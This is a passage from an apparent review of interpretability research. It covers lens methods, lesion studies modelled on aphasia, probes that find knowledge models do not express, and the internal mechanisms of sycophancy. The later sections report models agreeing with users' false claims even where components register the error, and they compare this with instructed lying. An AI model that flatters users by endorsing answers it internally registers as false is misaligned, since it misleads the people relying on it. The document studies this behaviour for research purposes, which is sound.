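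Researchers can improve on the plain lens by fitting a correction for each layer. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

where h is the vector at that layer, and A and b are numbers fitted to make the result match the model's final prediction. Hu and colleagues got similar results with both lenses, so the reversals on capitals are probably not just a matter of format.

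The tuned lens also has a drawback. It is fitted to predict the model's final output, so when a vector contains little information about that output, the lens chooses a common token, which is most likely to be right. This matters for the claim by Gupta and colleagues that models begin with a guess and then refine it. In the first layer of one model, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 per cent of top predictions, against about a third at the end. Later layers changed about 80 per cent of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern after greatly reducing how often the lens learned from the most common token, and they conclude that early vectors do contain little information about the answer. That is plausible, but if so, the early "guess" reflects missing information rather than an answer that the model represented and later replaced.

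An answer that can be read clearly from a model's activations isn't necessarily a decision either. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a classifier was trained to read a model's final answer from its activations as the model wrote out its reasoning. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the classifier was right 18 per cent of the time, which is about chance. It was right 86 per cent of the time one token before the answer appeared, but only 39 per cent two tokens after. A settled decision should stay readable for longer than that. The classifier was mostly detecting which word the model was about to write.

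### Damaging layers on purpose

Damaging a layer can show what the model needs it for, which reading the layer's vectors cannot. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to one layer at a time of the 40-layer picture-naming model LLaVA. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, amount of noise and share of units affected, and compared the model's errors with those of 278 people with aphasia.

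After damage to the first ten layers, the model mostly failed to give any valid name. Errors of meaning, such as "moth" for "butterfly", were most common after damage to layers 17 to 29. With damage to the upper layers, the model kept naming pictures correctly until the noise was strong, and then it often produced invented words. Average accuracy was 20.2 per cent with damage to the first layer and 71.9 per cent with damage to the last.

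This looks like the order in Levelt's theory, with meaning before word form, but a network without stages could show much the same gradient. Noise in the first layer passes through all the others and can grow on the way, while noise in the last layer goes straight to the output. An invented string such as "sassd", which LLaVA once produced for a tractor, also doesn't show that the model still had the concept of a tractor.

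The scoring makes that harder to find out. The most useful evidence for an expression stage would be a damaged model that can't name a tractor but can describe it as a farm vehicle with large wheels. But the researchers asked for a single word and, following clinical practice, counted both descriptions and empty outputs as "no response". A model that had kept the content but lost the word would therefore look the same in the scores as one that had lost both.

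The researchers searched 200,000 runs for the best match to each patient. For 97.8 per cent of patients, at least one noise setting reproduced the frequencies of six or more of the seven response types. When they drew only five settings at random, they matched 34.9 per cent of patients. They still matched 25.8 per cent when they drew each response type's frequency independently, which destroys the relations between types. LLaVA's errors therefore have some of the structure of aphasia, but much less than the 97.8 per cent figure suggests.

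The researchers' other work on the same model doesn't consistently tie each function to the same layers. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) found that errors of meaning peaked with damage to layers 8 to 20, and that the first five layers were fairly robust. Their tests included much weaker noise, which may explain part of the difference. A function's apparent location depends on how one damages the model.

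Fridriksson and colleagues also used patients' data to predict the location of brain damage from a mix of errors, and applied this method to LLaVA's errors. In 67 per cent of the settings for picture naming, the predicted damage correlated more closely with that of five patients with similar errors than with that of five random patients. The correlation was higher by only 0.013 on average. Much of that difference may come from the human data alone, since any humanlike mix of errors, even one made up by hand, should tend to produce a prediction that resembles the damage in patients who share it.

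In the comparison with 88 patients, Yang and colleagues examined which pictures were difficult rather than how often each error occurred. The model and the patients agreed most closely when the damage was to layer 22, just past the middle. Agreement peaked at layer 35 for errors of meaning and at the last layer for invented words that resemble the target. Selection among related words may therefore continue until close to the output. But on individual pictures, the patients' most frequent error, excluding failures to respond, was never the same type as the model's.

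Different language functions needn't be in different layers. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) damaged selected components to imitate Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and has little grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense. A classifier assigned 80 to 95 per cent of the outputs to the intended type. Because the researchers had fitted the models to language from real patients, some of the resemblance to aphasia was built in. Still, separate components in the same layer could handle wording and content, and an experiment that damages whole layers would miss this.

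If the last layers only express an answer, they must receive one that is already settled, damaging them must leave its content intact, and they must do the same job for honest and false answers. The multiple-choice and translation studies partly support the first condition. None of the damage studies properly tests the second, and none of this work compares honest answers with flattering or deliberately wrong ones. The best evidence for a late step comes from tasks that convert one form to another, such as an option to its letter or a concept to a Marathi word. The evidence that the last layers only put an answer into words is weak for English answers to English questions, which need no such conversion.

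## How much knowledge do probes find that the output does not show?

Even without a separate stage for wording, a model's activations could contain right answers that never reach the output. To find out how often this happens, researchers score the same answers twice, once with a probe on the activations and once with something an outside user could observe, such as the model's reply or the probability of each token. If the probe does better, they count the difference as knowledge that the output doesn't show. The size of the difference depends heavily on which observable score they choose.

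### Scoring the same answers twice

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to judge whether a model's answer was right. They used the activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", because probes worked better there than at the end of the reply. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets.

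They measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. The table compares the probe with the best method that uses only the output, either by scoring the answer from the probabilities of its tokens or by asking the model whether its answer is true.

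| Test | Mistral-7B, output | Mistral-7B, probe | Llama-3-8B, output | Llama-3-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Pronouns and gender stereotypes | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Maths problems | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This made little difference to accuracy on trivia questions that Mistral-7B usually got right. On questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer, or alternated between a right and a wrong one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases.

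A probe can detect an error without finding any trace of the right answer, just as a person may doubt that Sydney is Australia's capital without being able to name Canberra. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compare answers to the same question. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

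One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B strongly favoured "BMW". Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was correct did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

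Gekhman and colleagues asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. The candidates for each question were 1,000 sampled answers, plus the right answer if it wasn't among them. The probe had a higher K than any output score for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, which would raise a K of 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

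For 7.2 per cent of questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the expected answer a probability below 1 per cent, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. This would rarely happen by chance, because wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1 overall. These cases resemble the words in the naming experiments that models recognised but couldn't produce.

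With multiple-choice questions, the model doesn't have to come up with a name. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a probe to predict the right option from a model's activations. The probe did much better than the model on questions where a wrong answer was tempting. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B got 56.7 per cent right and the probe got 76.3 per cent. On questions that invite stereotypes about age, the figures were 59.9 and 89.1 per cent. But on four of the five tests of academic and scientific knowledge, the probe and the model were within one point of each other.

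Each probe relies on a few directions in the space of possible vectors. In the middle layers, the knowledge directions and the prediction directions were 60 to 80 degrees apart. In the late layers they were almost at right angles, about as far apart as random directions would be. Park and colleagues adjusted the vectors so that the prediction part matched the knowledge part. This raised Llama's score on TruthfulQA to as much as 73.5 per cent, and a Qwen model's from 58.8 to 64.1 per cent. But the adjustment puts the knowledge probe's result into the part of the vector that predicts the choice. The gain therefore shows that a model can use this result once researchers have put it there, but not that the model already had it in a usable form.

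### A model that answers YES every time

In September 2026, Villuri and colleagues argued that much of this supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

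The model answered YES to all 1,200 problems, so its accuracy at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones was exactly 50 per cent. But a probe on its activations separated the two with an AUC of 0.96. The problems came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training.

They then looked at the logit margin, here the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. A model restricted to these two words answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, as it was in all 1,200 cases. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Yet valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. Most of the information that the probe found had therefore reached the last step before the answer, but a strong bias toward YES kept it from affecting which word the model chose.

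To remove the tilt, the researchers subtracted one fixed number from every margin. They chose the number using 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to almost the same level. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the order of the cases broadly the same.

The tilt also explained why accuracy varied so much with the wording of the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steeply as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Across the same combinations, how well the margin ranked the cases varied much less. The unadjusted accuracy of a model with this tilt therefore mostly reflects how the question is phrased.

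In larger models, the probe found almost nothing that the margin missed. Its AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's in the 0.6B model, but only 0.010 higher in the 4B model and 0.008 higher in the 8B model. However, 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. With those counted as errors, the model's replies were 84.8 per cent accurate, compared with 94.2 per cent for its margin with one fitted correction.

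The 0.6B model had also done less logic than the probe's 0.96 suggests. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.82, because many altered conclusions sound odd on their own. When the only alteration was that two participants had swapped roles, the probe reached 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. The model had evidently worked out something from the premises, at least in those cases.

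The version of the 0.6B model without instruction training already tilted toward YES, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The tilt therefore can't have started as a tendency to please users learned from training on human preferences, though that training may have made it worse.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers don't indicate which statements are true. The knowledge is miscalibrated if the margin ranks true statements above false ones but a tilt puts every margin on the same side of zero. It is concealed if the margin ranks them no better than chance but a probe can tell them apart. It is absent if neither the margin nor a probe can tell them apart.

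The table gives an invented example with ten margins, five for valid conclusions and five for invalid ones. All ten are above zero, so the model always answers YES and is right half the time.

| Invented case | Margins for valid conclusions | Margins for invalid conclusions | AUC of the margin | Best accuracy after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 5.8, 5.1, 4.7, 4.2, 3.1 | 4.4, 3.6, 2.9, 2.5, 2.0 | 0.88 | 80% |
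| Concealed or absent | 5.8, 4.4, 3.6, 3.1, 2.0 | 5.1, 4.7, 4.2, 2.9, 2.5 | 0.48 | 60% |

The miscalibrated case has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion. The valid one has the higher margin in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22 ÷ 25, or 0.88. Subtracting 4 from every margin leaves four valid conclusions above zero and four invalid ones below it, so eight of the ten answers are right. The order hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.88.

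The other row contains the same ten numbers in a different arrangement, and no correction gets more than six answers right. A probe can help show whether this knowledge is concealed or absent. If a probe reaches 0.95 on new questions, the information is in the activations but the margin doesn't reflect it. If it reaches only 0.5, that probe can't recover any information, though a more complex one might.

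In a maze task, the knowledge was close to absent. The 0.6B model read an ant's moves on a grid and judged a statement about where the ant ended up. It again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, so the model probably no longer encoded the ant's position. For two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests some concealed knowledge.

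Some failures fit none of the three cases. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of options. It ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, so the information was present but attached to the wrong letters. Reversing every answer would fix this, but subtracting a number would not.

These cases show how to recover the information, but not why the answer was wrong. Suppose a model agreed with everything, whatever the evidence. That would be a choice of message, but it could raise every margin by a similar amount and so look like miscalibration. A successful correction is therefore consistent with a faulty final output step but doesn't prove that there was one.

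### Why readable information may go unused

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested how much information stays in the residual stream. They showed pictures of simple objects to three models that accept images and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes on the residual stream could recover almost everything about the scene, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention.

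The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that could change the answer, such as how badly the researchers had blurred the picture. When the probes could use more of the highest logits, they also detected details like the size and material of the sphere. Much of what a probe can read does not affect the reply. If a probe found "Canberra" in the activations of a model that answered "Sydney", the name might likewise be left over from reading the question and never have been a candidate for the answer.

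The apparent knowledge could also come from the probe itself, since it learns from labelled examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which the researcher gives the same inputs arbitrary labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model had represented. In a related check, Villuri and colleagues shuffled the labels within each logical structure and found that the chance of reaching 0.96 that way was at most one in a thousand.

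A control task can't rule out that a probe relies on clues visible in the text. To test for this, researchers need an answer-surface baseline, a classifier that uses only visible features of the answer, such as its length. Villuri and colleagues tried one in a second experiment, in which the models wrote conclusions themselves. For the 4B model, ten visible features predicted whether a conclusion was right with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, depending on how strictly the researchers graded it. Probes on the activations reached only 0.82 to 0.84. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many wrong answers without knowing any logic.

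Problem difficulty can also confound probe results. Before the models had written anything, a simple classifier predicted success on new kinds of problem better than any probe. It used four features, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt. A probe at that position may have learned mostly which problems are hard.

A probe that passes all these checks has found information that the model computed and that the text doesn't reveal. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

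### A readable belief and a poor move

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied models in games where the information a probe could read would help them play. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B every round, and the prompt lists the points for each combination of choices. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds.

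In an invented example, the opponent picks A 70 per cent of the time. Against an opponent's A, the model gets 2 points for A and 6 for B. Against an opponent's B, it gets 8 for A and 3 for B. On average, its choices would earn

A: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points

B: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 points

so it should choose B. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to read the opponent's probabilities from the activations just before the model chose. They call what the probe reads the model's internal belief, without assuming that the model acts on it.

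For all three models tested, choosing the best move for that belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama-3.1-70B's play was only 34.4 per cent of the way from random to optimal. The belief was still readable in the layers where the model's choice of move formed, so Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the information was available but the model failed to use it properly.

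However, a linear predictor that saw only the history of the game estimated the probabilities of the opponent's moves nearly as well as the probe, since the task is close to counting past moves. The probe may therefore have done some of the counting itself. But the same gap appeared when the researchers asked the models to state their estimates in words and worked out the best move from those, so the result doesn't depend on the probe.

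The model played poorly partly because of a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best move, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was best, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. The model still favoured A when the researchers relabelled the moves, much like the tilt toward YES. Correcting the margin between A and B might therefore recover some of the lost points.

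Sobotka and colleagues also changed the model's belief directly, by adding the probe's direction to the activations. In the repeated games, this moved the model's play toward what the new belief would lead one to expect in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So the belief had a weak influence on the move. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the model's play more, but didn't reliably earn the model more points.

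The last result makes it unlikely that the models had worked out the right move but failed to express it. They had one piece of information needed for the decision, but still had to combine it with the table of points. "Knows but does not say" describes this failure poorly, because the models may never have selected B.

### Which gaps remain

The result of Gekhman and colleagues holds up best against the argument about tilts. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a fixed number to every score does not change it. One of their output scores also comes close to the test that Villuri and colleagues ask for. The model labeled each answer A for correct or B for incorrect, and the researchers used only the probabilities of those two letters. This score ranks answers exactly as the logit margin between the letters does, and the probe still beat it in every comparison.

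A more serious concern is that the probe may have learned partly from visible features of the answers, such as what a well-formed name looks like. It was trained on right answers that matched the dataset's wording and on wrong ones that the researchers sampled with extra randomness, which can produce odd text. When the model never produced the right answer, the researchers added it in the dataset's wording, which would have given that answer an advantage. A baseline that used only the surface features of the answers would show how much this matters.

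The practical gain from the probe was also modest. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time on average. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3 per cent, and using the probe to choose raised it to 23.7 per cent. Nearly half the improvement was therefore possible without using the activations. When the researchers added missing right answers to the candidates, accuracy with the probe reached 32.0 per cent, so the larger obstacle was that those answers were missing from the samples.

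Orgad and colleagues' probes outperformed output scores on every test in the table. But a probe trained on one dataset rarely outperformed the logits on another, except where the tasks needed similar skills. On the pronoun test, a probe at the end of the question reached 0.82 for Mistral-7B, before the model had written a word. The probe may have partly detected which questions the model tends to get wrong. Having the probe choose among 30 answers to the same question avoids this problem, though visible differences between the answers could still have helped it.

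Park and colleagues guarded against a preference for particular letters by presenting each question with its options in several orders and using the prompt format that gave the most balanced choices. These steps don't remove a preference for or against a particular kind of answer. In about half of the stereotype questions, the right option is that the answer can't be determined. Llama-3.1-8B chose that option in 13 to 27 per cent of cases, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38 to 51 per cent. The probe could have learned from its training questions that this option is often right. Raising that option's logit by a fixed amount might close much of the gap without using the activations.

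*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports another gap of this kind. Its probes predicted whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. In four models, the probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of 920 requests. The models did much worse when they had to classify the same requests in words.

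Clues in the text don't fully explain this result. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes beat the best classifier that saw only the text by about 20 to 24 percentage points. One request said that a report called "Current Stock" listed 44 cables and asked how many it listed, which sounds like a question about inventory but doesn't require checking one. However, the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw only four examples. Some labels follow special rules, such as counting "Find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user means to book one. The probes may have been better mainly at applying those rules. The comparison with the models' written labels also doesn't show how much of the gap would remain after a correction to the logits.

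## Sycophancy inside the network: a correct answer overruled or never chosen

A model that answers YES to every logic problem does so without pressure from a user. In the Canberra case, the user has named a wrong answer, so researchers can run the question with and without the user's opinion and look for the layer where the two runs diverge. They have two explanations of what happens there.

In late overruling, the network settles on Canberra, and later layers replace it with Sydney. In early bias, before the network has chosen an answer, the user's claim reaches the position where the answer will appear, and the network picks Sydney directly. A tactful speaker might likewise draft a frank remark and withdraw it, or plan a tactful one from the start, and in both cases the message itself has changed.

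If late layers overrule the correct answer, the logit lens should show "Canberra" in the lead at some earlier layers, which should never happen if the bias comes early. Patching should also distinguish the two cases. With late overruling, copying in a vector from the neutral run before the overruling layers shouldn't restore the correct answer, because those layers would overrule it again. With early bias, copying one in should restore the answer even at layers where no answer is readable yet.

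### A right answer halfway through the network

The case for late overruling began with a study that involved no user opinions. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 language models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task before asking about a new item. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way. In a toy version, tomatoes, garlic and kale were labelled "sport", and the new item was a beet. The researchers suspected that the models knew the right label but imitated the examples anyway.

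In the early layers, the logit lens showed about the same accuracy whether the examples were right or wrong. The two accuracies then split at what Halawi and his co-authors call a critical layer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After that, right examples raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it. The table shows the results of disabling parts of GPT-J after layer 16, averaged over 14 tasks.

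| GPT-J after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong examples | Accuracy with right examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs disabled | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads disabled | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both disabled | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Five of GPT-J's late attention heads attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and raised the scores of those labels, which lowered accuracy when the labels were wrong. Silencing these five heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones by 38.9 per cent on average, while silencing five random heads barely reduced it. The accuracy figures are already corrected for a constant preference for particular labels, so a tendency to answer YES every time can't easily explain them.

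But GPT-J shows the effect unusually clearly. In GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX-20B, disabling the late layers raised accuracy with wrong examples by only 2.7 and 0.9 points. Forty consistent examples are also close to an instruction to use the labels that way, so following them isn't clearly a mistake. Among the results about overruling, this one most resembles a slip of the tongue, because the late heads copy a word from the preceding text. Upadhye and Futrell found that people's wrong words similarly tend to be likely continuations of what they have already said. But a speaker who had worked out the examples' rule and chosen to follow it would produce the same labels.

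Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the same pattern with user opinions. They tested seven models of similar size, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions. Before each question, the user endorsed a wrong answer with a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average the models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates sycophancy in the narrow sense.

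The researchers followed two of the models layer by layer. At each layer they applied the logit lens to the four letters and rescaled the result:

score of an option = (its logit − lowest logit) ÷ (highest logit − lowest logit)

The leading option scores 1 and the last scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the plain run moved towards the right answer and the other run moved towards the user's.

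Wang and colleagues describe this as late layers overriding learned knowledge, but they also say that the model never forms a strong preference for the right answer when the user has stated an opinion. If so, the later layers have no leading answer to override, or at least none that the logit lens can detect. Layers 16 to 19 of 32 are also nearer the middle of the network than the end.

Their causal test doesn't settle the matter. Copying a vector from the plain run into the opinion run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap induced agreement. But they swapped the vectors at Llama's last layer, layer 32, where a swap works no matter which layer the change began in.

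Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) make a stronger claim of late loss in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They gave three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters medical questions along with wrong hints attributed to people with different levels of expertise. Both the logit lens and probes indicated that the model's representation of the right answer disappeared at a late layer. More of it disappeared when the hint came from a higher authority, and letting the model reason step by step only partly reversed the loss. In terms of speech production, the frank draft would be gone by the time the model answers, rather than still present but overruled.

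The two studies disagree about authority. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models agreed about equally often with users who introduced themselves as beginners and those who introduced themselves as experts, with a gap of no more than 4.4 points for any model. Phrasing mattered more. Opinions in the first person drew 13.6 per cent more agreement on average than the same opinions attributed to "they". The results may differ because medical hints from a named kind of expert are a stronger cue than a user's self-description.

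### Heads that respond to a false claim

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) starts from the same example of a model agreeing that Australia's capital is Sydney, and asks whether such a model fails to detect the error or detects it and agrees anyway. Pandey tested twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey looked for attention heads that respond to false claims in two situations. In one, a user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model has to say whether an isolated statement is true or false. For each head, Pandey measured how much its average output changed between the right and wrong versions, using different facts in each situation. The heads with the largest changes were mostly the same in both, with a median overlap of 67 per cent and a range of 40 to 87. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top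 15 heads were shared, when about one would be expected by chance.

Silencing those 13 heads raised Gemma-2-2B's agreement with false opinions from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on factual statements only went from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a user who is wrong, without being needed for judging facts in general.

The signal also remains after training that changes the behaviour. When Meta updated the later training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement with false opinions fell from 39 to 3.5 per cent, but the overlap among the top 72 heads fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey then trained two small models to contradict false opinions. Agreement fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, while a probe trained on user opinions still detected false statements about as well as before.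 If a model keeps the signal and changes only how it uses that signal, sycophancy looks like a choice of message by a system that has registered the error.

The silencing experiment supports less than this, however. Gemma-2-2B originally contradicted 72 per cent of the false opinions, but without the heads it agreed with most of them. This shows that the signal was present and useful when the model disagreed. Pandey's conclusion is about the other 28 per cent, where the model agreed and the signal might have been overridden, weak or missing. An accuracy of 69 per cent, where guessing gives about 50, also suggests that the model didn't know many of the facts.

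The heads' effect also varies across models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false opinion in the test, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. Its accuracy on facts was 50 per cent before and after, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the model's knowledge was unaffected. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of the 57 shared heads with its average changed agreement by 3.5 points, which Pandey couldn't distinguish from the effect of random heads. Other interventions on the 70B models did work, including removing the whole direction associated with false opinions from the residual stream. Pandey suggests that large models spread the function over many redundant parts.

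A simpler explanation is possible in Gemma, where removing these heads could tilt the model towards "yes" whatever the user had said. When Pandey passed the heads' shared direction through the final output step, one end favoured words such as "none" and "nothing", and the other favoured words such as "yes" and "agreed". The tilt might not affect the model's accuracy at choosing between "true" and "false", but it would be visible if agreement with correct opinions rose about as much as agreement with incorrect ones.

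Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a right verdict that forms and is then overridden. The test compares replies in which the model resisted with replies in which it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked about three quarters of the way through the network, at 127 per cent above its final value. In Mistral-7B, the peak was 89 per cent above the final value. In Llama-3.1-70B the excess was zero, because the gap kept growing up to the last layer. The largest model therefore lacks the pattern that most directly suggests late overruling. Even in the two smaller models, a gap between the groups doesn't show that the right verdict was ever ahead in the replies that ended in agreement. Showing that would require the curve for those replies alone.

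### The overlap with lying on instruction

A model instructed to lie has a false message by design. If sycophancy used the same components, that would be a reason to classify it as a changed message too. Pandey tested this in seven models by telling them they were dishonest assistants and giving them a wrong answer to assert. Between 25 and 74 per cent of the top heads for sycophancy were also among the top heads for instructed lying. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the connections between heads had almost the same relative effects in both tasks, with correlations above 0.97.

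Pandey's own controls show that sharing heads with lying is weak evidence of sharing a decision to mislead. In Gemma-2-2B, 6 of the top 15 heads were shared with instructed lying, but 5 of 15 were also shared with a question-answering task from which Pandey had removed any judgement of correctness. Heads can also do different things in different tasks. Many of the same heads were active when users voiced matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but the heads' output to the residual stream was almost unrelated to their output for factual errors.

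Pandey's method of selecting the heads has a further problem. Both versions of each prompt contained a user's opinion, right in one and wrong in the other, so anything the model does simply because a user has expressed a view cancels out when the two are compared. The comparison finds heads that respond to falsehood but would miss a head that carries the user's answer whether or not it is true. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, and they chose their own comparisons to avoid the problem.

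### An opinion that arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues ran each multiple-choice question in three versions. In one example, the right answer is helium and the user suggests hydrogen.

| Run | Prompt | Model's answer | Reason for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Helium is option D, hydrogen is option B, and the user gives no opinion | D | Helium is right |
| Opinion | The same options, and the user believes the answer is B | B | The model adopts the user's answer |
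| Label-swapped | Helium is now option B, hydrogen is option D, and the user gives no opinion | B | Helium is still right, under a new letter |

The letter changes from D to B in both altered runs, but the model makes a mistake only in the opinion run. Anything the two runs share is probably part of how the model ordinarily finds an answer, and what appears only in the opinion run has to do with the opinion.

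They started from 2,476 questions in science, medicine and engineering. They kept those that a model answered correctly, continued to answer correctly under every relabelling, and got wrong after at least one false opinion. Of the questions that met the first two conditions for Llama-3.1-8B, 32.8 per cent also met the third. The first two conditions are a much stricter test of prior knowledge than the one behind the 63.7 per cent reported by Wang and colleagues.

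Up to layer 16, the logit lens gave all four letters about the same probability. After that, the right letter rose in the plain run and the user's letter rose in the opinion run. This matches what Wang and colleagues saw in the same model, and again the right letter did not lead before the user's letter did. But the lens shows only when an answer becomes ready for output, so the researchers used activation patching to find out when the opinion arrives.

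They took the vector at the last position of the plain run, copied it into one of the other runs at the same layer, and calculated how much of the original answer came back:

recovery = (patched margin − altered margin) ÷ (plain margin − altered margin)

By this measure, the patch in the imaginary Canberra case had a recovery of 0.75.

In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. A swap before layer 17 has almost no effect because later heads copy the new letter from the options. In the opinion run, recovery began to rise at around layer 12. So for several layers before the model retrieves an answer, the last position already holds something from the opinion that will steer the answer to B, even though no answer is readable there.

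Patching single heads revealed two groups. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both comparisons, and those important in one tended to be important in the other (correlation 0.85). These heads appear to fetch the answer, whatever it is. Some earlier heads mattered only when the user gave an opinion. Probes on the output of these "opinion heads" identified the user's answer well but not the right answer. Probes on the later heads found the right answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

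A few opinion heads had most of the effect in Llama. The questions were selected so that the model always agreed with the opinion, and replacing the output of four heads with their output from the plain run cut agreement from 100 to 13.5 per cent. Silencing a single head raised accuracy under a false opinion by up to 44 points and lowered plain accuracy by at most 6. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same order of events, but the opinion was spread across more heads. Replacing the output of ten heads still left agreement at 18.6 per cent in Mistral and 23.0 per cent in Gemma.

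These heads might already hold the content "hydrogen" in a form that the logit lens can't detect, or they might hold only a reference such as "the option the user prefers". To find out which, Chen and colleagues copied head outputs from one trivia question into an unrelated one. If a head holds content, this should make the first question's answer more likely in the second. A reference to the user's choice shouldn't have that effect, because it no longer refers to the first question's answer. Copying the late heads' outputs did make that answer more likely. Copying the opinion heads' outputs had only about a fifth of the effect, so these heads seem to carry mainly a reference that later layers have to resolve.

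When the user's opinion came in other forms, eight of the ten most important heads were the same each time. This held for trivia questions without options, for conversations where the user objected after a correct first answer and proposed another, as in the Canberra case, and for prompts where the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it or its letter. Unlike the late heads in the experiments with false examples, these heads evidently don't just copy a word from the prompt.

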